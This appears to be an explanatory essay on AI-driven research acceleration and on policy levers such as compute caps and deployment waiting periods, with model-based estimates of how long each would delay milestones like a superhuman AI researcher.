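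Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has helped but thinks that METR gives it too much credit. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Quadrupling both labour and compute makes progress four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

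Cotra concludes that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than it speeds up progress. Better methods are only one part of effective compute, so if training compute stays on its old trend, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, that speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas then run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current labour multiplier is around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, although people often overestimate their own productivity.

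Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human labour to their model. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute cuts time horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If AI multiplied the effective workforce tenfold in a year, the same equation would give a cut of only about 30 per cent. A shortage of chips would still slow the lab considerably, since even very productive researchers have to run experiments. But on this calculation, the longest delays they project look too long, unless γ falls as compute rises.

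METR's finding does not show that a software-only singularity has begun. Anthropic's research compute was growing quickly throughout the acceleration, so nobody has seen how well its AI researchers would do without that growth.

### How much compute new methods need

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute was needed for the experiments behind 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He based the estimates on the original papers.

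About half of the innovations would still have been possible if no project could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible on no more than eight H100s. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and every model in the paper was trained on one machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to check, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of those still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

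Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. This is strong evidence that some useful discoveries don't need a giant data centre, but weaker evidence about research today.

Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. He counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced them, but researchers may have run many failed experiments first, and labs often need much larger tests before they trust a method in an expensive training run. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which now matters much more, and it can't include methods that labs keep secret.

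Innovations have also become more expensive. Among those that needed significant computation, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If this continued until 2028, the typical project would use about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. But researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so past use overstates how much compute these innovations strictly needed.

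Barnett's caps are also far tighter than anything labs are now discussing. If a lab with a million H100-equivalents could use only 15 per cent of them to improve its models, it would still have 150,000, nearly 19,000 times his limit of eight H100s. Such a cap would limit how many experiments the lab could run at once and how large a model it could train, but the lab could still run every experiment in his study.

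### The AI Futures Project's model

In the AI Futures Project's model of AI-driven research, labour and compute produce better methods, and better methods and more training compute raise effective compute. A lab with more effective compute has more capable AI, which can do more of the research, so progress speeds up. In August 2026 the group added simulated training runs, because a lab benefits from most new methods only after it trains a model with them. This change made very fast acceleration less likely in the model.

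The model also needs an estimate of the effective compute required to reach the first major milestone, Automated Coder, which is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate this compute, using trends in time horizon, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

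They prefer the last of these and give a simple version. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three, guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder would mean a 20-times speed-up. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

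The group has used the full model to compare ways of slowing AI down. The compute cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November limits the share of a lab's compute that can go to capabilities research. A waiting period, or deployment lag, makes a lab do that research with older models for a set time after it trains a better one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of waiting periods and of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately.

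These results refer to different milestones:

- Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate nearly all white-collar work.
- Superintelligence comes later still, and the estimates for it are Gould and Bostock's.

| Limit | Milestone | Delay |
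|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | "Dangerous capabilities", not defined further | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5–5 months |
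| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | "Intelligence explosion", or runaway AI-driven progress | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. For waiting periods, he assumes that the lab keeps to the rule throughout the acceleration. For the longer period, he also makes the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Larsen and Dean call their figure for the cap a rough estimate.

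### Why one late training run matters so little

A lab that postpones a training run can use the chips for experiments in the meantime, so the model arrives late but is better than the one originally planned. The lab mainly loses six weeks of using the new model in its own research. If the new model would have made that research 6 per cent faster, the loss is 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The 6 per cent is invented to show how a small effect on research could produce a delay like the one Lifland estimates. He thinks his estimate is slightly too low. The delay would be much longer if the lab also stopped its experiments, or if the new model were a much better researcher than the old one.

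A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to one model after another. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the ability x of the model that researchers use, and they must use the model from L days ago. Then

dx/dt = k × x(t − L).

If ability grows exponentially at rate r, this gives r = k × e^(−rL). With no waiting period, r = k. Suppose ability doubles every four months when there is no wait, so three doublings take a year. A 14-day wait adds about 28 days to the time those three doublings take, a 60-day wait adds 111 days, and a 90-day wait adds 159 days.

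These delays are close to the published ones, partly by luck, since the number of doublings is invented. But the equation shows why the delay can be longer than the wait. Each model arrives late, so the work that depends on it also starts late. A later milestone has more doublings before it, so it slips further. The speed of progress has little effect on the length of the delay. If ability doubled every two months instead, a 60-day wait would still add about 102 days over three doublings, though that would be a much larger fraction of the time available.

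Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock argue that it is a weak one because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a sixth of a year.

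### Why a cap has a larger effect

In Larsen and Dean's example, a lab uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. Capping that share at 15 per cent would cut the lab's research compute by more than three quarters. If the lab's total compute quadruples each year, the cap puts its research compute about 12.6 months behind where it would otherwise be. A delay of about a year is therefore plausible if progress depends heavily on compute.

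The cap causes a longer delay when compute grows slowly. If the lab's total compute only doubled each year, the same cap would set research compute back by about 25 months. A shortage of chips or money would make a percentage cap more restrictive, although a lab that was already progressing slowly might have less need for a cap.

The cap covers both the compute for experiments and the compute that runs AI agents on capabilities research, so it limits both compute and labour in Tadepalli's formula. A waiting period only makes the lab use slightly worse AI researchers. If Tadepalli is right that compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the case for caps is stronger.

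In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean consider caps on AI R&D compute about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits. They also discuss a freeze, which would bar a lab from using any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research. They think the options are close enough that political feasibility should decide between them.

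### How reliable the estimates are

The AI Futures Project has recently changed its forecasts a great deal. In August, its three forecasters' median dates for Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming that companies went as fast as they technically could. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's report then implied that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

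The forecasters kept the model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which moved the median date for Superhuman AI Researcher to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. If the February date is right, a rule that starts in January would cover only the last weeks before the milestone. There is considerably more time if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was mostly catching up.

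Gould and Bostock's agreement with Lifland is also weak confirmation, because they used the same model. Their runs show that the calculation gives similar answers when other people do it, but any mistake in how the model links AI ability to research speed would affect both sets of results. A test of waiting periods would need evidence on how much a lab's research slows when its staff have to use last month's AI model. Anthropic could collect some of this evidence during its 14-day waiting periods.

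Most of these comparisons assume that a longer delay is better. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a separate economic model in which a lab can take compute for safety research from either capabilities research or customers. Taking it from capabilities research delays dangerous AI and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers still produces more safety research but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In the baseline, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, early safety research using compute taken from customers cuts it to 51 per cent, which is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

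Those percentages depend on an assumed starting risk and on how well safety research works, which nobody knows. But Gan's result is a good reason not to judge a limit only by how many days it adds.

### Evading the limits

Each estimate assumes that labs obey the rule. A lab could evade a cap by labelling capabilities research as something else or paying an outside company to do it. Labs could evade waiting periods too. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a lab can break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. An auditor who can't see what all the chips are doing can't be sure that none of them are running the newest model.

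Larsen and Dean admit that their basic system for disclosing compute use isn't secure enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would have too much to gain by cheating. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if labs tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of total compute, a lab that reported using 15 per cent of its compute for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent. If compute grew fourfold a year, the cap would then set research compute back by about ten months instead of a year.

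A lab might also comply with a waiting period while avoiding most of its effect. Amodei's proposed rule covers new models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could give its staff a series of small improvements and say that none was significant. Lifland assumes that the rule covers every improvement, so the real delay could be shorter than estimated.

### Rivals that don't slow down

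Slowing one lab does not slow the frontier by the same amount if others carry on, so most of these proposals would apply to every leading American lab. American law can't directly limit a Chinese lab, however. Unlike Amodei, Lifland still favours a complete pause while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused to cooperate, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

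Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, compute substitutes for researchers, which should make this advantage more valuable. But he notes that the argument could fail if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs apart, or if export controls broke down. Even without a cap, a single American lab with a tenth of the country's compute would have slightly less than a fully pooled Chinese project. If a cap limited the lab to using 15 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, while the Chinese project used 64 per cent, the lab would have about a fifth as much compute for that research.

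Slower progress at the American frontier would also slow China to some extent. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and worse methods to steal. This argument is convincing while Chinese labs are following, but the effect would matter less as they approached the frontier. Barnett's study also suggests that they already have enough hardware to develop many new methods themselves.

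Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-week waiting period would use up little of that lead. A cap that delayed American labs by a year could use up all of it, unless the cap also slowed Chinese labs or China agreed to a similar limit.
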